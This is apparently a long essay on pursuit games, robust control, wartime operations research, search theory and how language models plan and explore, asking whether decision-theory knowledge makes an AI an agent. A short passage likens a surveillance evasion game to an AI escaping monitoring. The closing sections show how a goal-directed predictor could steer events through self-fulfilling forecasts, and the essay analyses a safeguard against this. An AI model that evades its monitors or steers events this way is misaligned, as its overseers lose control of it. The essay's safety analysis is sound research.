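The most important of these boundaries is the barrier. Suppose the car has a turning radius of 10 metres and hits anyone who comes within 2 metres of its centre, and the pedestrian runs half as fast. The pedestrian stands 3.9 metres ahead and 0.8 metres to the right. If the car turns hard right, it reaches that spot after driving 4 metres. By then the pedestrian has run 2 metres, and if they ran almost directly sideways, the car only just touches them. This starting position is on the barrier. A pedestrian who starts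 slightly nearer the car's centre line can't avoid being hit on this pass, but one who starts slightly further out can dodge, and the car then has to come round again on a circle 63 metres long. A tiny change in position therefore causes a large jump in the time to capture. If both play correctly, neither can force the other across the barrier.

Merz (1971), in *The Homicidal Chauffeur*, shows that the left and right barriers meet in front of the car when

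capture radius / turning radius = μ·arcsin μ + √(1 − μ²) − 1

For a pedestrian at half the car's speed, this ratio is 0.128. A car with a turning radius of 10 metres can therefore catch the pedestrian from any starting position if its capture radius, the distance within which it hits the pedestrian, is more than 1.28 metres. With a smaller capture radius, the barriers enclose a limited region in front of the car, and a pedestrian who starts outside it can evade the car forever.

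Good play can look strange. If the pedestrian is close beside the car, the car may first have to turn away to gain room. The pedestrian's best reply can then be to run after the car, which delays its turn back.

The game has only two parameters, the ratio of the speeds and the ratio in Merz's formula, but Merz found more than 20 forms of solution, including one with fifteen stages. Isaacs had solved the game only for a narrow range of parameters. He thought game theory had achieved little in warfare partly because adding a second player makes problems much harder, and partly because mathematicians had produced few methods for getting actual answers.

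### Disturbance as an opponent

Engineers use the same equation to protect machines from gusts, wear and modeling errors. Robust control chooses the rule that performs best under the worst disturbance. In its best-known form, H-infinity control, the engineer plays against an imaginary opponent who chooses the disturbance and is penalized for its size.

The previous section considered an unstable system, x′ = x + u, with a running cost of x² + u². Add a disturbance w, so that x′ = x + u + w, and charge the opponent g²·w². If the future cost has the form P·x², Isaacs's equation becomes

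0 = min over u of max over w of [ x² + u² − g²w² + 2Px·(x + u + w) ]

The best control is u = −Px and the worst disturbance is w = Px/g². Substituting these into the equation gives (1 − 1/g²)·P² − 2P − 1 = 0.

| Price of disturbance, g² | Best rule | Cost from x = 1, no disturbance | Worst cost per unit of disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | u = −2.41x | 2.41 | 3.41 |
| 4 | u = −3.10x | 2.53 | 2.41 |
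| 2.25 | u = −4.05x | 2.85 | 1.87 |

The last column assumes that the system starts at x = 0 and measures disturbance by the total of w² over time. With an unlimited penalty on disturbance, the opponent does nothing, and the result is the linear-quadratic rule from before. The second rule performs 5% worse in calm conditions but reduces the worst case by 29%. It also stays stable under the modelling error that destabilized the first rule. If the system is really x′ = 3x + u, the second rule gives x′ = −0.10x, so deviations slowly shrink instead of growing. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) uses a game of this kind, between a "user" and an "adversary", to train a controller for a four-rotor drone.

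Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control*, say that assuming the worst makes a controller overly cautious when the disturbance comes from other drivers or companies with aims of their own. The usual alternative is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing their own rule alone, but it can fail badly if someone departs from the expected rule. In one of their examples, two players together make the state of an unstable system shrink by about 2% per step. If they contributed equally and one stopped, the state would grow by about 1.5% per step.

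One proposed compromise penalizes the imaginary opponent for departing from what the other players are expected to do. A very high penalty gives the Nash equilibrium, and removing the penalty gives H-infinity control. To use anything between these extremes, the designer needs some idea of what the other players want, which pure worst-case control doesn't require.

### Proving that a vehicle can avoid a crash

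Reachability analysis works out which states are safe, meaning that some series of actions can keep the system out of danger. In discrete time, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the equation

V(x) = min { l(x), max over u of V(next state) }

where l(x) is the present margin of safety, such as the distance to a wall. V is therefore the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller does its best, and a state is safe if V is not negative. To allow for the worst disturbance as well, one replaces "max over u" with "max over u of min over w".

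A car driving towards a wall at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs at least 25 metres to stop. If a slippery road could reduce its braking by up to 3 m/s², the safe distance rises to 40 metres. A safety filter can let any other controller drive until the car reaches that distance, then apply the brakes. The main limitation is the curse of dimensionality. A car model with five state variables and 100 grid points for each needs 10 billion values, so engineers use neural networks to approximate V for larger systems.

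The calculation is closely related to a chase. If a second aircraft might do anything, the first is safe from it only if a hostile pilot in the second couldn't force a collision. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) checks whether reachability software finds the correct barrier in Isaacs's game of two cars, in which both players have a minimum turning radius. Isaacs worked on collision avoidance at Hughes Aircraft after a series of widely reported accidents. When both pilots want to avoid a collision, the same equations apply with two maximums instead of a minimum and a maximum.

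### Missiles and fighter aircraft

The game of two cars can also represent a missile chasing an aircraft. *Aircraft Missile Avoidance* compares the region from which an optimally guided missile can force a hit with the region for a missile that uses proportional navigation. This standard rule turns the missile in proportion to how fast the direction to the target is changing. Such studies simplify the problem considerably, for example by keeping the motion in a horizontal plane. Weintraub and colleagues describe an early NASA study, which concluded that solutions to these games could give pilots useful information but were not yet ready to fly an aircraft.

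Learned controllers now fly fighter aircraft in trials. In May 2024 an AI-controlled F-16 carrying the US Air Force secretary pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, by September 2026 AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, and the next step was combat at longer distances.

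Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported in November 2026 that the Swedish company Saab had already tested an AI agent flying its Gripen E fighter in combat trials. *FQ-44A Fury* (Karaiosifidis, 2026) reported that two uncrewed American FQ-44A jets flew coordinated combat manoeuvres under AI control for the first time on 26 October.

Saab's agents trained for millions of simulated flight hours. Like the board-game programs described earlier, they could learn from a simulator without anyone solving the equations of the game.

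It is unclear how well such agents would do in a real war. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, announced in July that an AI agent had flown a converted standard F-16 while a pilot aboard monitored it. The program's manager said many hard questions remained about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI. Neither DARPA's announcement nor Saab's included results against human pilots.

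### Which conflicts the theory fits

A player can solve a differential game without understanding the opponent's psychology. The pursuer in the first example doesn't have to know whether the evader is frightened, clever or even human, because the guarantee holds against every possible response. This supports the earlier worry that a system could act against its operator without knowing anything about people.

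But the theory needs a lot of other information. Merz assumes that both players know their exact relative position, both speeds, the turning radius and the capture radius, and that their interests are directly opposed. Few human conflicts meet these conditions. A fraudster doesn't have equations of motion for a bank's investigators, and can't see what they already know. In a negotiation, both sides usually prefer some agreement to none, so a negotiator who assumed that the other side only wanted to cause harm would miss deals that benefit both.

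Mahapatra and colleagues studied a version of the game in which the chauffeur doesn't know the pedestrian's top speed. From some positions, the pedestrian can delay capture by starting slowly and then speeding up, because the car's best turn depends on how fast the pedestrian can run. In the simple chase on the open plane, the evader would gain nothing by starting slowly, because the pursuer should run straight at the evader whatever the evader's speed.

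Isaacs called restricted information the most vital area for future research. In *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion*, he chose what seemed to be the simplest nontrivial case of a marksman shooting at a target that tries to dodge. Even there, the marksman has no optimal strategy, though he can get as close as he likes to the best possible result. Researchers have since studied many games with noisy or missing observations, but people still have to specify what each side can do and observe.

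One surveillance game that Weintraub and colleagues mention is closer to what people fear from AI systems. The evader tries to leave a pursuer's detection circle as quickly as possible, and an AI system trying to escape monitoring would face a broadly similar problem. But the solution depends on the size of the circle and how both players move, and a company's monitoring software has no obvious equivalent of either. The AI system would first have to find out what the monitors detect and how people respond.

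### Teaching robust control without games

A textbook could avoid the language of conflict. *Competitive Control* (2021) defines H-infinity control without mentioning an opponent, as minimising the largest possible ratio of cost to disturbance energy. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) starts from a risk-averse controller and shows that a game against an adversary leads to the same equations and control rule.

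Avoiding the language wouldn't hide much, though. Finding the largest ratio still means maximising over w, and a capable reader could soon notice that someone might be choosing w. Mathematicians made this connection quickly. Pontryagin's group developed its principle for one controller in the 1950s, and D. L. Kelendzeridze had extended the technique to two players by 1961.

Developers could leave out more by teaching robust control only for linear systems with quadratic costs, as in the example above. That version has no barriers and no positions from which a car should turn away from its target. It would still cover many machines that run close to a fixed operating point. Developers would mainly lose reachability analysis for vehicles, although people could run that software separately and give the science system the results. But even the linear theory includes a basic form of pursuit, because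 Ho, Bryson and Baron used a linear-quadratic game in early work on pursuit and evasion.

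## Wartime operations research and the theory of search

In Isaacs's games of pursuit, both players can see each other, but a submarine's best defence is staying hidden. Finding submarines became one of the main tasks of operations research, the scientific study of how to run military operations. During the Second World War, British and American scientists with little or no military training advised commanders on convoys, bombing and air patrols. Their record is a rough test of how much general methods help in an unfamiliar domain.

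The test is rough because these scientists drew on military experience as well as general knowledge. The physicist Patrick Blackett, who led the best-known British groups, had served as a naval officer in the First World War. At RAF Coastal Command, which protected shipping from the air, his group worked with officers who had long experience of submarine warfare.

### Depth charges set too deep

The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) reports that in the first two years of the war, only about 1% of aircraft attacks on German U-boats definitely sank the submarine, and another 2.5% probably did. Crews often set their depth charges to explode 100 to 150 feet down, but a charge was likely to sink a U-boat only if it exploded within about 15 to 20 feet of it.

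In 1941 the physicist E. J. Williams, a member of Blackett's group, analysed the attack records. In about 40% of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. Williams estimated that such a boat was about ten times as important a target as one that had dived earlier, because its position was known much more precisely. But a charge that exploded at 100 feet could do little damage to it.

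The mathematics here was mostly subtraction and an estimate of how far a diving submarine could move. The data mattered more, and the group later improved it with photographs. Crews thought they usually missed by about 20 yards along the line of attack, but the photographs showed errors of 50 to 60 yards. The crews were also aiming about 60 yards too far ahead. The group calculated that dropping the charges 100 feet apart instead of 36 would raise the share of attacks that sank a U-boat from 19% to 26%, and Coastal Command accepted its advice to do so in March 1943.

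Access to commanders also mattered. Another paper had made the same point about surfaced submarines in December 1939, but the depth-charge settings stayed too deep. Although Williams's group reported directly to the commander-in-chief, it had to wait until July 1942 for a detonator that worked at 25 feet. Nobody from the group was at the meeting where the air staff decided to develop a 600-pound bomb, a decision the Air Ministry's history calls almost certainly a mistake.

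In *Methods of Operations Research* (1951), Morse and Kimball, who had both worked in the US Navy's research group, credit the shallower depth-charge setting with doubling the results. By 1944 about 40% of attacks on visible U-boats were lethal, compared with 2% or 3% in 1941. Better explosives and training also contributed, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the analysis.

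### Larger convoys

A U-boat attack sank about the same number of ships whether the convoy was large or small. If an attack sinks five ships, a convoy of 25 loses 20% and a convoy of 50 loses 10%. The important step was to measure the percentage of ships lost. Morse and Kimball point out that someone who looked only at the number of sinkings might conclude that convoy size made no difference.

Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025) explain another advantage of large convoys in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*. If four convoys with six escorts each merge into one, it covers four times the area of each original convoy, but its perimeter is only twice as long. The 24 escorts can therefore sail twice as close together, and a U-boat is about half as likely to slip between them. A single large convoy is also harder to find than four small ones.

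Accounts differ on who raised the question of convoy size. Morse and Kimball write that the authority in charge of convoys requested the study, and that the same report would have had no effect if it had gone to anyone else. A review published by the Naval Submarine League quotes Blackett's view that research groups usually found the vital problems themselves. In either case, the findings had to reach someone with the power to change the size of convoys.

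The advice also depended on how the Germans attacked. U-boat commanders usually tried to get close to or inside a convoy and pick out individual ships. If they had stayed outside and fired salvos at the whole convoy, a large convoy would have been a denser target, and a ship in a convoy four times the size would have been about twice as vulnerable. British naval analysts had considered this possibility as early as 1940.

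Lloyd and colleagues tested this tactic with a simulation of convoy SC107, which lost 15 ships to a pack of 14 U-boats in 1942. In the simulation, 16 U-boats firing salvos sank 29 ships. The Germans never adopted the tactic, partly because they had no comparable research groups. The same kind of geometry therefore supports large convoys against one tactic and small ones against another, and planners could learn which tactic to expect only from intelligence about the enemy.

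### Searching the sea from the air

Coastal Command's scientists used a simple formula for air patrols:

expected sightings = speed × hours flown × search width × density

Density is the number of surfaced U-boats per square mile, and search width is the width of the strip the crew effectively covers. Suppose aircraft fly for 100 hours at 150 miles per hour and cover a strip 4 miles wide. They search 60,000 square miles, so if there is one surfaced U-boat per 10,000 square miles, they should see six. If they see only three, either the crews are missing half the boats or the boats are spending less time on the surface.

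The formula would work equally well in a search for whales, but its inputs here came from wartime sources. The Admiralty estimated the U-boat traffic through the Bay of Biscay from radio direction-finding and other intelligence, and the scientists estimated the search width from crews' reports. The scientists used the results to defend the Biscay patrols against critics who wanted the aircraft for bombing Germany. A committee on U-boats debated the question in March 1943, and the head of Coastal Command then decided to strengthen the patrols. Between May and early August, the patrols sank 28 U-boats and damaged 22.

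On 5 August the U-boats went back to crossing the bay underwater by day, and 32 of them crossed that month without loss. The formula was still correct, but the density that went into it had changed.

In one case, the scientists found that a theoretical prediction was misleading when they checked it against patrol records. A radar laboratory had calculated that the range at which an aircraft could detect a submarine would rise with the square root of the aircraft's height, so an aircraft at 8,000 feet should have had twice the range of one at 2,000 feet. The air staff's policy was to fly high. The records showed little or no gain above 2,000 feet with the radar then in use. The real range rose more slowly than predicted, and unwanted echoes from waves spread further as the aircraft climbed.

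### General habits and local facts

These cases are good evidence that a way of working can move between domains. In another Coastal Command project, the biologist C. Gordon supervised a study of how to schedule flying and maintenance. Observers recorded the state of each aircraft in one squadron every half-hour, and the scientists increased the flying until the mechanics always had work waiting. The squadron beat its previous record for flying per aircraft by 61%.

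In an even simpler example from Morse and Kimball, soldiers were queuing to clean their mess kits at two tubs for washing and two for rinsing. An analyst noticed that washing took three times as long as rinsing and suggested using three tubs for washing and one for rinsing. The change raised capacity by 50%, and on most days the queue disappeared. Morse and Kimball add that some soldiers may have had the same idea but had no way to get it to anyone who could act on it.

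Little of this work needed advanced theory. The Air Ministry's history mentions a plan for air patrols during the Normandy landings as one of the few Coastal Command studies that required fairly intricate mathematics. The scientists mainly brought a habit of counting, a knowledge of probability and a willingness to question what crews believed. Blackett wrote in 1941 that numerical thinking could help "to avoid running the war by gusts of emotion". A system could have all of these traits without seeing a textbook on sequential decisions, since the scientists themselves had no textbook on operations research.

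*The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* describes a study in which the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University compared eight machine guns with four heavier cannon for a fighter attacking a bomber from behind. The machine guns were better under four of the five assumptions about how easily aircraft were damaged, but the cannon had a 20% advantage under the fifth. The group lacked the data to tell which assumption was right, so the choice depended on tests of how vulnerable the aircraft were.

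Research also suffered when it was done away from operations. In 1943 Fighter Command's research section moved briefly from the command's headquarters to another town, away from the operations and intelligence staff. According to the Air Ministry's history, its work soon fell below standard.

### Koopman's theory of search

The mathematician Bernard Koopman, who worked in the US Navy's anti-submarine research group, developed a more formal theory. He asked how to divide limited search effort between several places when the target stays still and the searcher knows only the probability that the target is in each.

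The standard version assumes that if the target is in an area, the chance of finding it there is

1 − exp(−effort)

where one unit of effort is enough to sweep an area equal to the whole region once. If the sweeps fall at random, some overlap and others leave gaps, so one unit finds the target only 63% of the time. A perfect detector moving in neat, parallel strips would find it every time. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered the exponential formula fairly realistic for many military searches but unsuitable for some others.

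Suppose a target is in area A with probability 0.7 or in area B with probability 0.3, and the searcher has two units of effort. If a is the effort spent on A, the chance of finding the target is

0.7 × [1 − exp(−a)] + 0.3 × [1 − exp(−(2 − a))]

At first, effort in A raises this chance at a rate of 0.7, compared with 0.3 in B, so the searcher should start with A. The rate for A falls as 0.7 × exp(−a) and reaches 0.3 when a is about 0.85. Both areas are then equally worthwhile, so the searcher should split the remaining 1.15 units evenly, for a total of 1.42 units in A and 0.58 in B.

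| Plan | Effort in A | Effort in B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| best split | 1.42 | 0.58 | 0.663 |
| split in proportion to the probabilities | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.663 |
| equal split | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.632 |
| A only | 2.00 | 0 | 0.605 |
| best split for the wrong probabilities (0.3 and 0.7) | 0.58 | 1.42 | 0.534 |

The optimal plan raises the chance of detection by only about 3 percentage points over an equal split, and it does almost no better than dividing effort in proportion to the probabilities. Confusing the two probabilities lowers the chance by about 13 points. Doubling the total effort, for example by sending twice as many aircraft, would raise the chance to 0.865 even with an equal split.

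The gain can be much larger when there are more places to look. Suppose there are ten areas, one with a probability of 0.7 and the others sharing 0.3 equally. Spreading two units of search effort evenly over all ten succeeds only 18% of the time, while the best plan puts both units into the most likely area and finds the target 61% of the time. But anyone who knew the probabilities would probably search that area first without the theory.

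The best plan for this kind of search also requires no looking ahead. The searcher always puts the next bit of effort where it will help most, and the plan is optimal whenever the search ends. Hong (2022), in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans*, calls such plans a cornerstone of search theory. Planning ahead becomes more useful if the target moves or travel between areas takes a long time.

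### Lost submarines and aircraft

After the war, analysts used the theory to look for wrecks. The US Navy submarine *Scorpion* disappeared in the Atlantic in May 1968. A team led by John Craven combined underwater sound recordings with experts' estimates of how it might have sunk, and mapped the probability that the wreck lay in each place. The Navy found it that autumn, close to one of the most likely places on the map.

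Such a map depends partly on judgement. Hong points out that the target's position has no true probability distribution, so the search team has to choose one.

The search for Air France flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how a wrong assumption can mislead searchers. Ships listened near the aircraft's last known position for the beacons on its flight recorders and heard nothing, so later searches concentrated on other areas. In 2011 analysts allowed for the possibility that both beacons had failed, which made the original area likely again. Searchers found the wreck there within about a week.

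A simplified calculation shows why the beacons mattered so much. Suppose an area has a 50% chance of containing the wreck, and listening there would detect a working beacon 90% of the time. If the searchers hear nothing and assume the beacons work, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the wreck is there to 9%. If they allow a one-in-three chance that the beacons are dead, the same rule lowers it only to 29%.

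Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in March 2014. Analysts used satellite signals to estimate where in the southern Indian Ocean it had crashed. Ships searched 120,000 square kilometres of seabed but had not found the wreck when that search ended in January 2017. Search theory can help divide up a search area, but it can't provide better evidence about where the aircraft went.

### Several inventors of sequential analysis

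Sequential analysis, the theory behind the stopping rule for testing catalysts described earlier, also came out of the war. US Navy inspectors testing samples of ammunition and other products often felt they could stop early when the results were clearly good or bad. The Navy asked the Statistical Research Group when this was justified.

The economists Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman worked on the problem in 1943. According to Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), they realised that a test designed to allow early stopping might save more than it lost by being less efficient when run to full length. They made some progress, then passed the problem to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked out the general theory. Thousands of wartime factories used the technique, according to the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*.

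The work was secret, but Abraham Wald was officially an enemy alien and wasn't allowed to see secret material. Wikiwand's *Abraham Wald* repeats a colleague's joke that someone should snatch each page away from him as soon as he wrote it. A federal court solved the problem by quickly making him a citizen.

Others found related methods despite the secrecy. In Britain, George Barnard led a Ministry of Supply group that worked on similar problems, and he published a summary in 1946. The encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* adds that in 1943 the American Walter Bartky published a multi-stage sampling method very close to a special case of Wald's theory.

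Alan Turing had arrived at sequential analysis in 1940 or 1941 while breaking German naval codes. Good (1979), who was Turing's main statistical assistant, describes this in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*. Turing took the logarithm of the factor by which each piece of evidence multiplied the odds, so that his team could add up the results. His unit was the deciban, and a factor of 10 is worth 10 decibans. In the catalyst example, each run moves the total up or down by about 6 decibans, and the scientist stops when it passes +12.8 or −12.8.

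Turing also calculated the expected weight of evidence to judge a code-breaking procedure before using it. In Good's view, this partly anticipated the measure of information that Lindley proposed for experiments in 1956. Turing's contribution stayed secret until the 1970s, and by then statisticians had long had the same ideas from other sources.

Wald, Barnard and Turing worked on different problems, but all of them received evidence piece by piece and had good reasons to decide quickly. They also shared a background in mathematics and probability, so their work is stronger evidence that experts can rediscover the method than that anyone could.

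### Industry and RAND

Morse and Kimball wanted managers in industry and government to use operations research too. They reported almost universal success in civilian work, though as founders of the field they were hardly neutral. They insisted that analysts should report directly to the executive who makes the decisions, as they had in the war. By 1950 there was an operations research club in London, and several American universities taught the subject. De Guenin wrote his extension of Koopman's theory while working for the oil company Esso in Paris.

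Dynamic programming grew out of similar military work at the RAND Corporation. Dreyfus reprints Bellman's account in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*. In the summer of 1949, Bellman asked Edwin Paxson, who had been an expert on aerial gunnery during the war, what RAND was interested in, and Paxson suggested decisions made in several stages. One of Bellman's early equations, which he called the gold-mining equation, came from the study of repeated military strikes.

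Bellman said he chose the name "dynamic programming" to hide his mathematics from Charles Wilson, a Secretary of Defense who hated the word "research". The story is probably not quite accurate, because Bellman dates the choice to 1950 and Wilson took office in 1953. INFORMS's *Richard Bellman at RAND* reports that Bellman joined RAND in 1953 and counts more than 300 RAND documents by him, on subjects including biology and game theory.

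Bellman developed the method for decisions with uncertain results, and later admitted that he should have seen years earlier that it also applied to control engineering. Once he made the connection, he could use the same equations in both fields.

Bellman was much less confident about social problems. He thought mathematics and computers couldn't solve them because nobody knew how to describe a society well enough, what a decision would lead to, or exactly what the goal was. Hunting submarines was easier because the goal was clear, a few numbers described a patrol fairly well, and Coastal Command had records of thousands of flights that showed what had worked.

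## Knowing the theory and running a planning loop

Coastal Command had most of a planning loop before any scientist arrived: a goal, aircraft, records of past flights and a routine of flying again the next day. The scientists improved how it chose between its options. A language model trained on every textbook on sequential decisions, by contrast, can state the theory but may have no goal to apply it to and no way to act, and it may not follow the theory even when it has both.

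### The parts of a loop

| Part | What it does | What sequential decision theory supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | ranks possible results | nothing |
| World model | predicts what actions will lead to | methods for learning a model, but none of the facts |
| Proposal of plans | produces options worth considering | search methods, which need domain knowledge when there are many options |
| Evaluation | compares the options | most of what is needed, including the Bellman equation |
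| Action | changes something in the world | nothing |
| Memory | keeps what matters from the past | the rule for updating beliefs |
| Repetition | starts the next round | reasons to plan again, but nothing that runs the loop |

A loop can also run without any theory. In the version of the drifting-instrument problem where nobody can see the drift, the best policy is to recalibrate after every fifth run. A counter that triggers recalibration when it reaches five carries out this policy perfectly, and only the person who set it needed the theory.

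### Knowing without doing

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models act on what they know about exploration. The study used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which are small and now old. Each prompt described a room with coloured buttons and listed the results of the model's earlier presses. Each button gave a random reward around its own fixed average, and the model had 50 presses to earn as much reward as it could.

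With ten buttons, the two larger models tried 65% of them on average, and the smallest tried 40%. They mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses and kept pressing the best one they had found. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if its rewards were low. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, all three sizes tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

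To separate knowledge from behaviour, Schmied and colleagues asked the 27B model to write down the UCB rule, which gives a bonus to options that have been tried only a few times. The model then had to calculate each button's score and press a button accordingly. They counted the calculation as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, which it did 87% of the time. They called a press optimal if it went to that button, and greedy if it went to the highest-scoring button among those the model had already tried. Even when the calculation was correct, 58% of presses were greedy and only 21% were optimal.

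In one example, the model had pressed only blue and green. It gave blue a score of 1.17 and green 1.47, and correctly gave the untried buttons infinite scores. It then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed green.

This looks as much like a reasoning error as a gap between knowledge and action. The model got credit for knowing the answer because its list included infinity, but it then compared the scores wrongly. Either way, being able to recite a good exploration rule did not lead the model to explore.

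Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning, with the buttons' payouts as the reward. Regret fell for both, and the share of the ten buttons that the 2B model tried rose by about 12 percentage points. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share from about 50% to 70%. They did not report repeating the UCB test after training, so it is unclear how far the gap narrowed.

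Simpler remedies worked at least as well. The 27B model did almost as well as UCB when the software made it try every button once at the start. Training a model to imitate 32,000 recorded UCB games lowered its regret to about UCB's level. Records of the button presses alone worked as well as records that included the calculations, so a model can learn to explore from examples that don't state any theory.

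### Newer tests of exploration

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek play games of 100 rounds, choosing between two planets in each round. When planet X had gold 75% of the time and planet Y 25%, the models chose X in 95% to 98% of rounds at the least random setting. They rarely went back to check Y. When both planets had gold 25% of the time, the models still chose the same planet in 80 or more of the 100 rounds in at least 90% of games.

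That persistence did not lower the models' scores, because the planets were equally good. The high score in the unequal case was partly luck, since the models nearly always started with X, which was the better planet. The test also limited each answer to a single letter, so the models could not reason before choosing, and the results are weak evidence about models that can.

A program outside the model can supply some of the missing exploration. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) describe one in *DORA Explorer*. It prompts a model for several different actions, scores them by how likely the model was to write each one, and picks one partly at random. In bandit problems, it gradually makes the choice less random. They tested it with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, over 500 rounds.

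| Method | Share of rounds on the best arm |
|---|---|
| Llama with no randomness | 10% |
| Llama with very random word choice | 68% |
| Llama with DORA | 70% |
| UCB | 82% |

DORA was only slightly better than random word choice here, where an action is just the name of an arm. It can help more in text adventures, where random word choice may produce the same action in different words or a command the game can't parse. In one set of these games, it raised the score of another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, from 31% to 46%.

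Small models that search research papers for answers can show the same gap. In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe how such a model may correctly work out that the answer is in a different section, then repeat the search that just failed. To fix this, they trained the model to write a short plan and then follow it. On a measure that combines accuracy with the number of steps, their 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as models with 32 billion parameters.

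Larger and newer models can also fail to apply some of their knowledge, as Gemini 3.1 did with its elaborate optimisers in ARIA's alloy test.

### Doing without knowing

Game-playing programs, by contrast, can plan well without any knowledge of the theory. AlphaZero plays superhuman chess but can't state a theorem. It is only a partial example, because the people who wrote its tree search knew the theory well. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned its own world model instead of starting from the rules. It matched AlphaZero at chess and Go and also learned dozens of Atari games, but its tree search was still hand-written.

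Planning can also develop in a network without any programmed search. The puzzle game Sokoban requires planning because a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck for good. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, with no planner and no separate world model. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a network of this type and found that its internal activity represented where it was going to push the boxes. They could change what the network did by altering this activity to represent a different plan. The network also solved more puzzles when it had extra computing time before its first move.

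Erik Jenner and colleagues had found something similar in 2024 when they studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, without its search. In positions with a single best line of play, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy.

These networks learned from a great deal of play with a clear measure of success, not from textbooks or other text, so a filter on text would not have affected them. But their skill is narrow, and the Sokoban network can't play chess, let alone schedule a laboratory's experiments.

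### Where agents stand in late 2026

The evaluation group METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. This was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase per year.

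To finish a task that long, a model has to keep track of its goal, notice when a step has failed and try something else. The best systems can therefore run a planning loop for long stretches, at least in software, which suits them because tests give quick feedback and most mistakes are easy to undo. A 50% success rate is also a low standard. If failure were equally likely in every hour of work, a model with a 27-hour horizon would still fail about 10% of four-hour tasks.

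Physical control has improved as well. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o could often identify what an Atari game required but could not do it. In Montezuma's Revenge, it identified the need to fetch a key but mistimed its jumps and scored zero. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but precise control is clearly now possible.

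These gains probably did not come from reading more decision theory, since Gemma 2 could already write down the UCB rule. Practice on long tasks and better software around the models probably contributed much more.

### Keeping the knowledge and limiting the rest

If knowing the theory does not make a system an agent, developers could allow that knowledge and limit the other parts of the loop, which is LawZero's approach. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that agency depends on affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and that removing any one of them greatly reduces the risk. Each is a matter of degree. A weighing scale has very limited affordances because it can only display a weight. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a system that only estimates probabilities from data need not prefer any outcome.

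On this view, a science system could safely learn all of sequential decision theory if it had no goals and few ways to act. Bengio, who leads the research on a planned system called Scientist AI, told 80,000 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". The system would answer questions by estimating the probability that a statement is true.

Human writing is a problem for this plan because people write to persuade, sell and deceive, and a model that imitates their writing may pick up their aims. LawZero would therefore rewrite the training data to record who said what. For example, the false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" would become the true statement "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth." The system would have to explain why Ptolemy wrote this, and would separately estimate whether the claim is correct.

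Goals could also enter through training. If developers rewarded a forecasting system for what happened after it published its forecasts, they would favour versions whose forecasts influenced events. LawZero's safeguard is consequence invariance, meaning nothing in training may depend on the effects of the system's answers. The system learns from a fixed set of records, and developers can't reward it for results in the world or choose between versions by how well they did in use. It can still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers.

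This rules out the reinforcement learning that made Schmied and colleagues' models explore more. In effect, LawZero designs the training to preserve a gap between what the model knows and what it does.

### What consequence invariance forbids

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal definition. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the predictor gives to y when x is true. Let σ be any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. The predictor is consequence-invariant if

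Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

for every such σ. In other words, it treats futures alike if they differ only in ways that the prior can't distinguish.

They illustrate this with a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step. The predictor publishes a probability that the next step will be up. The true probability then becomes whatever it published, as long as this is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so a predictor with a goal could steer the number without ever being wrong. To bring the number to 10, it would publish 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above.

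Consequence invariance forbids this because nothing in the setup distinguishes up from down. If the predictor publishes 75% when the number is 5, it must publish 25% when the number is −5, but steering towards 10 requires 75% in both cases. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rule would still allow steering towards 0, because 0 is the same distance from 5 and −5. They require the symmetry only of the training process, since a partly trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

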